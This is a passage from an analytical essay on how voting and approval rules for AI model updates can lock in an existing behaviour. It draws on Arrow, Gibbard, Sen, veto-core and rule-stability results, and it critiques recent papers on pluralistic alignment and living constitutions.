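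Users can also influence later versions by choosing which outputs to share or recommend, because developers may train on what spreads. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as repeated selection by an owner and the public. The owner picks from the model's outputs and trains the next version on its selection. The public then picks from the new version's outputs, and its choices go into the data for the next round. Both choose at random, but are more likely to pick outputs they prefer.

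Falahati and colleagues prove that what the model produces in the long run depends on how much the two parties' favourite outputs overlap.

| Owner's favourites | Public's favourites | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a and b | a and b |
| a and b | b and c | b |
| a and b | c, with b preferred to a | b |

When the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive, so c disappears in the second row although the public likes it as much as b. When they don't overlap, the public can only choose among the owner's favourites. Much of the owner's advantage comes from the assumptions, under which each new version reproduces the owner's selection exactly before the public chooses.

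Falahati and colleagues also prove that if the two parties' favourites differ, selection of this kind cannot simultaneously keep what only one party likes best, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. The proof assumes that tastes never change, that training reproduces the selected outputs perfectly, and that the model's own outputs eventually make up nearly all of its training data. Their simulations show the same narrowing, but with artificial points in a plane, so they illustrate the theorem and provide little evidence about deployed models.

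In this model, the range of behaviours narrows without anyone vetoing anything, because outputs that lose in one round are rarer in the next. If a kind of answer became half as common with each new version, it would be about a million times rarer after twenty versions. Reviewers might still prefer it, but the developer would be unlikely to find it when looking for candidates. Adding new human-written material would break the assumption that the system's own outputs dominate the data, and could bring such answers back.

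## Changing the review rule or the default

New candidates cannot change a stuck system's behaviour if none of them can pass the approval rule. The parties could try to change the rule, but they usually have to approve that change under the old one.

Changing the rule is therefore no help in getting one particular candidate adopted. Parties who want a new rule only because it would let x replace q can adopt x directly if they form a winning coalition under the old rule. If they don't, they can't change the rule either. In the main example, O would keep its veto for the same reason it refuses x. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) makes a similar argument about rules that require a fixed number of approvals. A reform is more likely to pass before the parties know which updates it will let through, when each can still hope to gain from it.

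### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Barberà and Jackson call a rule self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it. In their model, each voter has a known probability of favouring a change, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. A rule that requires s approvals is self-stable when:

*for every other number of approvals, fewer than s voters prefer that number to s.*

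If all voters have the same chance of favouring a change, they all want simple majority rule, even if each of them opposes 99 changes out of 100. However the vote splits, a voter is more likely to be in the larger group, and so wants the larger group to win.

When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each favour a change half the time, the fourth three times in eight, and the fifth three times in sixteen. The first three want the rule to require two approvals, the fourth wants three, and the fifth wants four.

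| Approvals needed now | Who votes for a different number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | 2 |
| 2 | the two most cautious | 3 |
| 3 | the three least cautious | 2 |
| 4 | all but the most cautious | 3 |
| 5 | all five | 4 |

This group would switch between two and three approvals for ever. A rule can also get stuck. In a group of ten where six nearly always favour change and four nearly always oppose it, the six would like to require only four approvals. But if the current rule requires seven or eight, they don't have the votes to lower it.

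Many constitutions have a separate, stricter rule for changing the rules. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every group. This stability is a drawback if the rule is bad.

California had the opposite arrangement. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and in 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. Similarly, a developer's board that can rewrite the review policy alone can free a stuck system at any time, so the reviewers' vetoes last only as long as the board wants them to.

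### Why unanimity gives way and dictatorship does not

Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that treat all voters alike, which excludes a veto for the overseer. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops this restriction. His main interest is in organisations run by blockchain software, which together manage over $13.6 billion and whose members can vote to change the voting rule. He calls a rule f self-maintaining if:

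*for every other rule g, a motion to replace f with g fails when the votes are counted under f.*

Each party votes for the rule under which it expects to get its way more often. The table shows how many times in 16 each of the four parties gets its way, assuming, as Rae does, that votes are independent and equally likely to go either way.

| Rule | O | A | B | C | Who can bring in the next rule |
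|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | all four |
| Any three of the four | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | A, B and C |
| Any two of the three reviewers | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | A and B |
| Either A or B | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | A |
| A alone | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | nobody |

All four parties gain by giving up unanimity. The three reviewers then gain by excluding O. A and B neither gain nor lose by excluding C, so they might vote for it. If they do, A can seize control with its own vote.

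Gafni proves that with such unbiased, independent voters, every rule has a path to dictatorship except those that already maintain themselves. He assumes arbitrary tie-breaking, so indifferent voters may vote either way, and a self-maintaining rule must stay in place however they vote. Under this assumption, the only self-maintaining rules are dictatorship and two others. One never approves anything, which is permanent lock-in. The other always does the opposite of what one voter asks, so that voter can turn it into a dictatorship by voting dishonestly.

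The result changes if indifferent voters always support the existing rule. A and B would then refuse to exclude C, and the series would stop at "any two of the three reviewers". A rule that requires the consent of both A and B also stays in place. It gives each of them their way 12 times in 16, which Gafni considers fairer than a dictatorship, where one gets their way 16 times and the other 8. This way of breaking ties suits the review of updates better, because an indifferent party in such a review does not count as consenting.

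The rule "O and at least two reviewers" does not maintain itself even then. Suppose somebody proposes a new rule under which either O and any one reviewer, or A and B together, can approve an update. O would get its way 13 times in 16 instead of 12, A and B would each get theirs 11 times instead of 10, and C would get its way 9 times instead of 10. O, A and B would vote for the new rule. O would lose its absolute veto, but its own proposals would pass more easily.

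Gafni cites the European Union as historical support for his result about unanimity, since the Treaty of Lisbon moved many policy areas from unanimity to qualified majority. He also quotes a textbook's explanation that a British Conservative government had been willing to give up its veto because unanimity was blocking market reforms it wanted. His American example fits less well. The Articles of Confederation required every state's consent to an amendment, but the constitution that replaced them bypassed that rule by taking effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

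Gafni acknowledges that the model's voters are short-sighted. When the reviewers exclude O, C doesn't consider that A and B may exclude C next. If it did, it might prefer to leave the rule alone. The model also covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it cannot represent a choice among several candidates. It treats every decision as equally important, but a security team that fears one disastrous update more than ten missed improvements may want to keep unanimity.

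Gafni also extends the model to voters who care about making correct decisions as well as having power. Large committees can then be stable, because a majority vote is wrong less often when more people vote. The stable size shrinks as individual judgement improves, so he suggests that AI that helps people make better decisions might lead to a smaller ruling group.

### Expiry dates, overrides and trials

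The parties can also change what happens when they fail to agree. Suppose the incumbent expires at the end of the year, and the developer must switch the assistant off unless a winning coalition approves a behaviour for the next year. If having no assistant is worth 0 to everybody, all four parties prefer x, y and z to that default.

An expiry date therefore ends the lock-in, but which behaviour replaces q depends on who makes the last proposal. O would propose y, and the security team and the evaluator would have to accept it, even though they think it is worse than q. If the security team made the last proposal, it would choose x. As with the school budgets in Oregon, a bad fallback gives the proposer more power. If two parties hold out until the deadline, users lose their assistant. Falling back on last year's version would do less harm, but if the parties like it about as much as q, it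 will be about as hard to replace.

An override lets a large enough group overrule a veto. If the three reviewers can overrule O when they all agree, the winning coalitions become the same as under "any three of the four", so x replaces q. O then has to train and run a behaviour it voted against, and may do so slowly or badly. The override also removes the veto's guarantee that updating eventually stops.

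In a trial with automatic rollback, a candidate runs for a fixed period, and then q returns unless a winning coalition votes to keep the candidate. Parties who refuse an update only because they fear they could not reverse it may accept a trial, like the security team that would have accepted looser limits for one month. A trial can also correct errors of judgement. It doesn't help when the parties know what they want and disagree. If O allowed a trial of x, O would still vote to end it.

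A short trial can also miss slow faults. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and takes 90 days on average to appear, a 30-day trial has only a 28% chance of revealing it. Rollback cannot undo every kind of harm, since an attacker who steals customers' data during the trial keeps it. A good update will also lapse if the parties cannot agree to extend it.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

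Another approach gives everyone a limited power to reject behaviours. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking the option they like least, and the one that remains wins. With w included, the main example has the five behaviours that this procedure needs for four parties.

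| Order of striking | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, B, C | x | y | z | w | q |
| C, B, A, O | z | y | q | x | w |

No party ends up with the behaviour it likes least, but the order of the vetoes can affect which behaviour wins. The evaluator, B, likes y and z equally little. If the order is random and B chooses between them by tossing a coin, w wins two-thirds of the time and q wins the rest. Limiting vetoes in this way makes change possible but doesn't guarantee it.

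In 1981 the game theorist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups. With m options and n voters, a group of k voters can strike:

*m × k/n options, rounded up to a whole number, minus 1.*

A group blocks an option if its members all prefer every option in some other set to it and can together strike everything outside that set. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group blocks. With five options and four voters, k voters can strike exactly k options, so O blocks x, A blocks y and C blocks z, leaving q and w in the core. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) reports that an option is in the core exactly when some order of striking can elect it, which is why q and w are the two behaviours in the table.

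Moulin proved that this core is never empty. No method that gives groups of equal size equal power can guarantee a smaller one. Ianovski and Kondratev simulated four voters ranking options at random. On average, the core contained 35% of the options when there were five options and 11% when there were two hundred. An incumbent picked arbitrarily from a long list would therefore probably be outside the core, although real reviewers don't rank options at random.

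Ianovski and Kondratev also remove the dependence on order. In their method, every option starts with the same capacity, and all the voters use up the capacity of their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. In the main example, w is the last option left, whether the evaluator starts with y or z. Candidate x still cannot win, because O can always strike it.

A developer that controls the list can defeat the method. Suppose it replaces y with five nearly identical versions, which all four parties rank in the same order. The list now has nine behaviours. A and B together can strike only four, too few to remove every version of y, while O and C can use their four strikes to remove q, x, z and w. The best version of y is then the only behaviour in the core. Reviewers who accept rationed vetoes therefore also need a say over what goes on the list.

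### Very long lists of alternatives

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, extend the proportional veto core to lists that may be infinite, such as all the statements a language model could write for a divided group. They measure sets of alternatives by how often a chosen source, such as the model, would produce them. A group blocks an alternative if:

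*the share of alternatives that all its members prefer > 1 − the group's share of voters + ε*

Here ε is a small allowance that makes blocking slightly harder. When ε is zero, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it.

On the scale of refusals, if every point from 0 to 10 counts equally and ε is zero, the core runs from 3.5 to 6.5, which is narrower than the locked-in range of 2 to 9 under unanimity. The evaluator and the security team make up half of the parties, and they can block any point below 3.5 because they both prefer more than half of the scale to it. The developer and the customer can block any point above 6.5 for the same reason.

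Chooi and colleagues show that random samples of voters and alternatives are enough to find a suitable option. They tested this on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so no real group voted. Their method found statements that met the condition with a small ε, while familiar voting rules such as plurality sometimes chose statements that met it only with a large ε. Language models also wrote good compromise statements, but did much worse when poorly matched to the population.

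The source of the alternatives now plays the role that the list played. Chooi and colleagues warn that this source must be broadly acceptable to the voters, because it determines how much each group can block. If the developer's model supplies the alternatives, it could add many versions of y to the list even if nobody intends it.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, point out another weakness of the proportional veto core, which is that it can reject options that almost everybody finds acceptable and keep one that nobody does. In their version, voters cannot help to block an option they find acceptable. If O admitted that x was acceptable, it could no longer strike x, and x would stay available alongside w. But O would then have a reason to call x unacceptable. This method also produces a set of permitted options, so the parties still need a way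 to choose among them.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules with an adjustable balance between protecting minorities and following the majority. A review panel could set that balance differently for safeguards and for matters of style.

### A constitution that stays open to revision

Some developers train a model on a constitution, a document that sets out the values the model should follow. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a process for revising such a document as society changes. Citizens suggest provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens decides. If people still disagree about a provision after deliberation, the document records the minority's wording next to the main text, so that an alternative is ready for the next revision.

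A simulation of the process had 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, with developers in half the seats. Some citizens acted in bad faith by proposing harmful provisions or flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement. Each run lasted 100 rounds and passed if at most 10% of the adopted provisions were harmful. At least 95% of runs passed with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith if they all proposed harmful provisions, and with up to 80% if they all flooded the committee. Giving developers at least three quarters of the seats removed nearly all the danger, but only because every developer in the simulation is assumed to act in good faith.

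The committee fell behind even when everybody was honest. It could handle 20 items a round, and citizens made 20 new proposals a round, so every challenge to an existing provision lengthened the queue. By the end, an average of 465 items were waiting, enough for another 23 rounds of work, and only 77% of harmless proposals had entered the document. Too little review time can therefore keep a provision in place even if everybody would approve its replacement.

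The simulation tests resistance to sabotage much more than openness to change. One in five settled provisions becomes part of a protected core that nobody can reopen, although Beltoft and colleagues say a real process might allow reopening. They describe no step in the simulation that removes a provision, and no provision changes from harmless to harmful or back. The results therefore don't show whether the process would replace an outdated provision.

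### Replacing the reviewers

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses a different source of lock-in. Retraining a model whenever people's values change is expensive, so developers may put it off. Freedman's method learns a small set of components that can be combined in different proportions to approximate many people's preferences. A "jury" of people simulated this way then ranks several possible answers to each question, and a voting rule picks one. To update the system, the developer asks new people a few questions and estimates each person's proportions, leaving the components unchanged.

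Because the jury chooses each answer afresh, no earlier answer stays in force by default. Old opinions can still persist through old jurors. Freedman therefore proposes a sliding window, which keeps only the jurors recruited in the last ω periods. This is an expiry date for the reviewers. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the error from out-of-date jurors is at most:

*(ω − 1) × δ/2*

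If δ is 0.1, a window of five periods gives an error of at most 0.2, and a window of eleven at most 0.5. A shorter window is more up to date but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

Freedman illustrated the method with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values she specified by hand. Juries answered questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The most frequent winner for a jury drawn equally from all three centuries never matched that of the twenty-first-century jury under any of the four voting rules she tried. The example shows how jurors from earlier centuries can hold back a change, but it is not evidence about how real opinions develop.

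The window also does not update the components. If people come to care about something that no combination of the original components can express, new jurors cannot vote for it. The developer would have to learn the components again, which the method was designed to avoid.

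## Where the impossibility theorems of voting apply

Each remedy for lock-in has a drawback, and the impossibility theorems of voting theory show that some drawbacks are unavoidable. Each theorem lists conditions that look reasonable and proves that no voting rule can meet all of them. Such a theorem limits the review of updates only if review has to meet every one of those conditions.

### Arrow's theorem and the missing ranking

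In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a group could turn its members' rankings into a single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that no method can meet all at once if there are more than two options. The table applies them to the rule "O and at least two reviewers". Under this rule, one behaviour ranks above another if a winning coalition prefers it, and the two tie if neither ranks above the other.

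| Arrow's condition | Does the rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever the parties prefer | yes |
| Weak Pareto: if every party strictly prefers c to q, c ranks above q | yes |
| Independence: the comparison of two behaviours depends only on how the parties compare those two | yes |
| Non-dictatorship: no party's strict preference always prevails | yes, since O cannot adopt y alone |
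| Social ordering: the results form a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties | no |

The main example shows why the last condition fails. Behaviour w ranks above q, but x ties with both, because O prefers each of them to x and the three reviewers prefer x to each of them. In a proper ranking, two behaviours that both tie with x would also tie with each other. If O alone decides, the results match O's own ranking, but O is then a dictator in Arrow's sense.

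Review doesn't need a ranking because it only decides whether one candidate replaces the incumbent. Allan Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to independence and a requirement he calls fixity. Fixity means that the group's choice follows from a preference relation that doesn't depend on which options are available. The behaviour a review ends with also depends on where it started, as in the main example.

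Arrow later defended the ranking by arguing that it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to it. Review lacks this advantage. Take the ring of a, b, c and d again, with a veto for O, and suppose the system starts with d and a, b and c each come up for a vote once. If the order is c, b, a, then all three pass and the system ends with a. If the order is a, b, c, then only c passes and the system ends with c. So Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a fair review of updates, but a review that avoids the theorem this way gives some power to whoever sets the order of proposals.

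### How consistency creates vetoes

Some theorists hoped to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing a group's ties to be inconsistent. If the group strictly prefers a to b and b to c, it must still strictly prefer a to c. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, showed that this relaxation leaves only what he called liberum veto oligarchies, if Arrow's other conditions hold. In such an oligarchy, one set of people carries any issue on which its members agree, and each member can block any change.

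Unanimity is an oligarchy of all four parties, and a rule that requires only the consent of O and A is an oligarchy of two. The rule "O and at least two reviewers" is not an oligarchy, but its verdicts lack the consistency that Gibbard's theorem requires. In the ring, b ranks above c and c above d, but b does not rank above d, because only O and A prefer b to d.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Charles Plott showed that this weaker consistency is enough to make a group's set of best options independent of the path. The outcome of review can still depend on the path, because the system can have only one behaviour. Suppose everybody prefers both of two candidates to q, but they disagree about which of the two is better. If every change needs unanimous approval, whichever candidate comes up first replaces q and then stays, because someone prefers it to the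 other.

A still weaker requirement is that the group's preferences never form a cycle, but even this tends to give somebody a veto. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) describes Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's 1972 result that some party has a veto under any rule that never produces a cycle and satisfies weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if two options tie and one party then shifts towards either, that option wins. Review rules often lack this property. For example, suppose an update needs approval from O and at least two reviewers. If A and B support it while O and C oppose it, the update still fails after C changes sides.

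Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, replaced positive responsiveness with two conditions that approval rules usually meet. Neutrality means that the same rule applies to every pair of behaviours, and monotonicity means that extra support never harms a candidate. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) gives the result in a general form:

*If a rule meets these conditions and never cycles, then however we divide the parties into groups, with no more groups than there are behaviours, at least one group has a veto.*

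A group has a veto here if nothing can pass when all its members object. If there are at least as many behaviours as parties, each party can form its own group, so one party must have a veto.

Nakamura's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose that none of the groups had a veto. For each group, the remaining parties could then adopt an update without it. These coalitions have no member in common, since every party is missing from one of them, and there are no more coalitions than behaviours, so votes can cycle. Under "any three of the four" with three behaviours, for example, we can divide the parties into O, A, and a group of B and C, and B and C together have a veto. With four behaviours, we can put each party in its own group. No party can then block a change alone, and the rule can cycle, as it did in the ring.

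A learned system has far more possible behaviours than it has reviewers. A review that treats all behaviours alike must therefore either give at least one reviewer a veto or risk endlessly replacing one behaviour with another if the reviewers' preferences conflict in certain ways. If such conflicts are unlikely, a developer may reasonably accept that risk to avoid a permanent veto.

Rules that are not neutral can avoid giving anyone a general veto while there are few options. When d alone needed everybody's consent, the four parties could choose among four behaviours without cycles, and nobody could block every change, though each party could block a move to d. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, show that once there are more options than people, somebody must have such a partial veto, even if the rule is neither neutral nor monotonic. As the number of options grows,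 the share of pairwise decisions that this person can veto approaches 100%.

Giving up independence as well allows a rule with no cycles and no such veto. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose one, called Split Cycle, in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. A candidate defeats another if a majority prefers it and, in every cycle of majorities that contains both, its margin over the other is larger than the smallest margin in the cycle. Split Cycle treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

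In the ring, however, every majority is three to one, so no behaviour defeats any other. A developer that used Split Cycle to decide whether to replace the incumbent would keep whichever of the four it started with, although three of the four parties prefer a particular alternative. The rule stops the cycling but locks in the incumbent, without any single party causing it. Because whether one behaviour defeats another can depend on which other options are listed, a developer could sometimes save the incumbent by adding an option that completes a cycle.

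### May's theorem and the advantage of being there first

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that with two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and is positively responsive. Review deliberately breaks the second condition by favouring the incumbent behaviour, so the theorem is not an argument for deciding every update by simple majority. If the parties split two against two over an update under "any three of the four", the incumbent stays, whichever of the two behaviours it is.

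This rule counts as neutral in Blau and Deb's theorem because the theorem treats a failed vote as a tie, and c needs the same support to beat q as q would need to beat c. In practice some system has to run after a tie, and under review it is always the incumbent. The rule "O and at least two reviewers" also treats voters differently, since only O has a veto.

May's theorem is still useful as a benchmark. If the three reviewers are never indifferent and O has no vote, "any two of the three" is the only rule that meets all the theorem's conditions, so any other rule must favour a reviewer, favour a behaviour or ignore some changes of mind. Whether favouring the incumbent is justified depends on matters outside the theorem, such as how much testing the incumbent has had and how easily a bad update can be undone. McKelvey's theorem shows that even a rule that gives the incumbent no advantage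 can lead to almost any behaviour over many votes.

### When honest voting stops being the best policy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that pick one winner from at least three possible outcomes. Under any such rule, unless one voter is a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

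A single vote on one update has only two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply. A party that knows which outcome it prefers, and cares only about this vote, can never gain by voting for the other. But a series of votes can have three or more outcomes. Suppose any two of three reviewers can approve an update, and two candidate updates, r and s, come up one after the other.

| Reviewer | Ranking, best first |
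|---|---|
| A | q, r, s |
| B | s, q, r |
| C | r, s, q |

If r comes up first and everybody votes honestly, A and B reject it. B and C then replace q with s, which A likes least. A does better by voting for r, even though A prefers q to r. Candidate r then passes with C's support, and A and C keep it when s comes up.

If s comes up first, honest voting would replace q with s and then s with r, which B likes least. B therefore votes against s, its favourite, and q survives both votes. Strategic voting can dislodge or protect an incumbent, and an outsider who saw only the votes would misjudge what A and B prefer.

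The theorem also assumes that voters may have any preferences. Preferences are more restricted on the scale of refusals, where each reviewer prefers whatever is closer to its ideal, so the developer could ask each reviewer for a number and adopt the median. If the ideals are 4, 6 and 9, the median is 6. The security team, whose ideal is 9, gains nothing by saying 10, because the median stays at 6, and saying 5 would lower the median to 5, further from its ideal. This works only if the developer can train the system to the chosen number and no reviewer keeps a veto over the result.

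### Reviewers who decide within their own fields

Developers might avoid joint votes by letting each reviewer decide the matters that concern it most. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this can force a group to choose one option even though everybody prefers another. The conflict can arise when at least two people each have a pair of options between which their own preference must prevail.

Suppose a developer can offer one trial of an assistant that edits files unattended. The trial can run on the security team's computers, on the customer's, or not at all. The security team and the customer each decide whether it may run on their own computers.

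| Party | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Security team | nowhere, security team's computers, customer's computers |
| Customer | security team's computers, customer's computers, nowhere |

The security team would rather have no trial, but if there has to be one, it wants to watch it closely. The customer wants a trial but would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Because the security team prefers no trial, it refuses to host one. The customer would rather host the trial than have none, so it accepts. But both would have preferred the trial to run on the security team's computers.

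Ordinary review avoids this conflict because its members can refuse a change but cannot impose one. If any trial needed both parties' consent, the security team would refuse. The result would be no trial, which is the security team's first choice, so no alternative would be better for both. However, the customer couldn't get a trial even on its own computers.

The paradox arises because each party cares about what happens in the other's field. A security team that foresees the customer's decision can avoid the paradox by volunteering to host the trial. Separate fields are easiest to define for permissions and settings at different sites. Retraining usually changes behaviour in several fields at once, in which case no reviewer can decide any field alone.

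### Three rejections with no agreed fault

Suppose an update must be safe, accurate and affordable, and each of the three reviewers thinks it fails a different test.

| Reviewer | Safe | Accurate | Affordable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | reject |
| B | yes | no | yes | reject |
| C | yes | yes | no | reject |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | reject |

Philosophers call this kind of case a discursive dilemma. The reviewers unanimously reject the update if they vote on it as a whole, but it passes all three criteria by two votes to one if they vote on each criterion separately. Each reviewer is consistent, but the developer can't name a fault that most of them see, so it has little idea what to repair.

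The choice of procedure can therefore decide whether q stays. Suppose each reviewer judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An update that meets all three criteria passes 72% of the time if a majority settles each criterion separately, but only 52% of the time if a majority of overall verdicts decides. Voting by criterion passes more good updates because a reviewer's single mistake affects only the vote on that criterion, whereas in an overall verdict it turns an approval into a rejection. Voting by criterion also passes more bad updates, since one that fails exactly one criterion passes 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for overall verdicts.

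The assumption of equal judgement favours voting by criterion. If A is the security team and knows much more about safety than the others, a two-to-one vote that the update is safe lets two less informed parties overrule the expert. The developer could then let A decide the safety question alone, and A would reject the update.

Voting by criterion also rewards dishonesty. B thinks the update is inaccurate and can block it by voting with C that it is unaffordable, even though B doesn't believe this. A developer that asks for reasons as well as votes is more likely to notice, because B would have to defend its claim about cost.

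### Combining preferences during training

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a system's answers, and the developer usually trains a reward model to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the system to produce answers that score well. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a system this way while respecting democratic norms, by which Mishra means treating everybody equally.

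Many voting rules, including majority rule, treat everybody equally, and Arrow's theorem shows only that each of them must break another of its conditions. Mishra's example can show which condition a reward model breaks. In it, 30% of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2.

Mishra uses the example to show that different voting rules can produce different winners. The example does show this, but the paper swaps the two results. Answer 2 has the most first-choice votes, but answer 1 wins by 55% to 45% once answer 3 is eliminated and its supporters' votes go to their next choice.

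If people compare each pair equally often, answer 2 wins 60% of its comparisons, answer 3 wins 47.5% and answer 1 wins 42.5%. A standard reward model, which gives each answer one score and fits the scores to the comparisons, would rank them in that order, with answer 2 above answer 1, although most people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. If answer 3 were not on the list, answer 1 would rank first. The reward model therefore produces a full ranking with no dictator, but it violates independence. This makes the choice of answers to compare more important than it looks, but it doesn't make training from human feedback impossible.

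Mishra also argues from Sen's theorem that a system trained democratically cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person, but the paper's example does not produce this conflict. One person ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The private judgements put statement 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. Both people agree only that 3 is better than 1, so the order 2, 3, 1 is consistent with the private judgements and with what they agree on.

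Sen's theorem is sound, but it applies to a chat assistant only if users care about what the assistant tells other people. If they don't, the assistant can avoid a stereotype for one user and speak bluntly to another without causing a conflict like the one over the trial. Some users do care, especially about dangerous or hateful answers, but this is a weaker basis for Mishra's claim that alignment with all users is impossible.

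Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups. Publishing the rules would help auditors regardless of Arrow's theorem. A narrower group may disagree less, but the theorem applies even to small groups choosing among three options.

Neither of Mishra's arguments concerns the approval of a finished update. Training has to produce some behaviour, so the danger when people disagree is that many of them will dislike the result. The danger in review is lock-in, because review can end with no change. An update that scores highest in training can still be rejected at review. In the main example, a developer that trained on the sum of all four parties' scores would produce x, which has the highest total, but O would veto it.

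### Measuring how far a system responds to people

Bachmann and colleagues apply voting theory's conditions to AI systems that are too complicated for proofs. They treat a deployed system as a voting rule whose inputs are a user's request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer. They propose counting how often the system breaks a condition, instead of requiring that it never does, because its answers vary at random.

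One condition is that nobody should get a worse answer by stating their preferences than by staying silent. A tester could run the same requests with and without one person's preferences and count how often stating them made that person worse off. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a low count, because it shows only that some combination of preferences will cause a failure, and that combination may be rare among real users. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried these measurements on a real system, and the results would depend heavily on which requests the tester chose.

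They leave the developer out of the group whose preferences count, because the developer ultimately decides what the system is like. This is reasonable when measuring how well a system responds to everybody else. In the review of updates, however, this exclusion would leave out O, whose veto is often why q stays.

The closest they come to discussing review is proposing that people with a stake in a system agree, before development, on the tests it must pass and the scores it must reach. They suggest using the median of the proposed thresholds to limit the influence of extreme or strategic answers. They recognise that people may later disagree about whether the finished system has met a threshold, and that this may need another collective decision, but they don't propose a procedure for it. A separate vote on each threshold could approve a system that every voter would reject as a whole, as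 in the case of the three criteria.

Their framework excludes the monitoring and maintenance of deployed systems. It therefore covers the decision to release a system for the first time, when there may be no incumbent, but not the decision to replace a version that people already use.

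## How to check whether a behaviour is locked in

One approved update is enough to show that the old behaviour was not locked in. Showing that a behaviour is locked in is much harder, because the developer has to rule out every available candidate update, including those nobody has thought of proposing. If the candidates can be listed, the developer can ask the parties about each one. Otherwise it has to rely on a sample, or on what it knows about the shape of the parties' preferences.

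### Checking a list

For a list, the check has four steps.

1. Fix the incumbent, the available candidates and the approval rule.
2. Ask each party whether it prefers each candidate to the incumbent.
3. For each candidate, see whether the parties that prefer it form a winning coalition. If they do for even one candidate, the incumbent is not locked in.
4. If they never do, choose a standard of what counts as better and look for a blocked candidate that meets it. If there is one, the incumbent is locked in against improvement by that standard.

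With x, y and z on the list, the main example takes twelve questions. Under the rule "O and at least two reviewers", the third step yields no winning coalition. The fourth shows that q is locked in against improvement as measured by the majority standard and by the sum of scores, but not as measured by the Pareto standard. Adding w to the list takes four more questions and changes the answer at the third step.

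The developer could save time by asking O first, since O's refusal is enough to rule out x. But if it stopped asking after O refused, it wouldn't learn who else objected, and it needs that information to find the cause of the lock-in.

To see whether a party's veto keeps q in place, we can remove the veto by counting that party as consenting to everything and repeat the third step. The same test works for parties without a veto. The table gives the results when only x, y and z are available.

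| Party counted as consenting | Passes under "O and at least two reviewers" | Passes if all four must agree |
|---|---|---|
| O | x | x |
| A | y | nothing |
| B | y, z | nothing |
| C | z | nothing |

Under the first rule, only O has a veto, and it binds because x would pass without it. The reviewers have no vetoes, but any one of them could let something through by dropping its objection. Under unanimity, all four parties have vetoes, but only O's binds by itself. If w is available, C's veto also binds, because only C dislikes w.

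Removing one veto at a time can miss cases where several parties block the same candidate. Under unanimity, if neither A nor B supports y, removing only one of their vetoes leaves y blocked, but removing both lets it through. A safer method is to list, for each candidate, every party that did not support it.

### Checking a point in a space

Sometimes a geometric test can replace the list of candidate behaviours. Suppose all parties must agree to a change, and each judges behaviours by their distance from its own ideal. An incumbent behaviour in the convex hull of those ideals is then locked in even if the developer can produce every possible behaviour, so it is also locked in if the developer can produce only some of them.

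To find out whether the incumbent is in the hull, we look for a weight for each party such that:

*no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the ideals is the incumbent.*

This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of parties. The four ideals from before, with refusals first and explanations second, are (2, 2) for O, (9, 2) for A, (6, 9) for B and (4, 4) for C. If the assistant is at (5, 4), weights of 22/49 for O, 13/49 for A, 14/49 for B and 0 for C solve the program. Anybody can check the arithmetic, which proves that no candidate could get all four votes.

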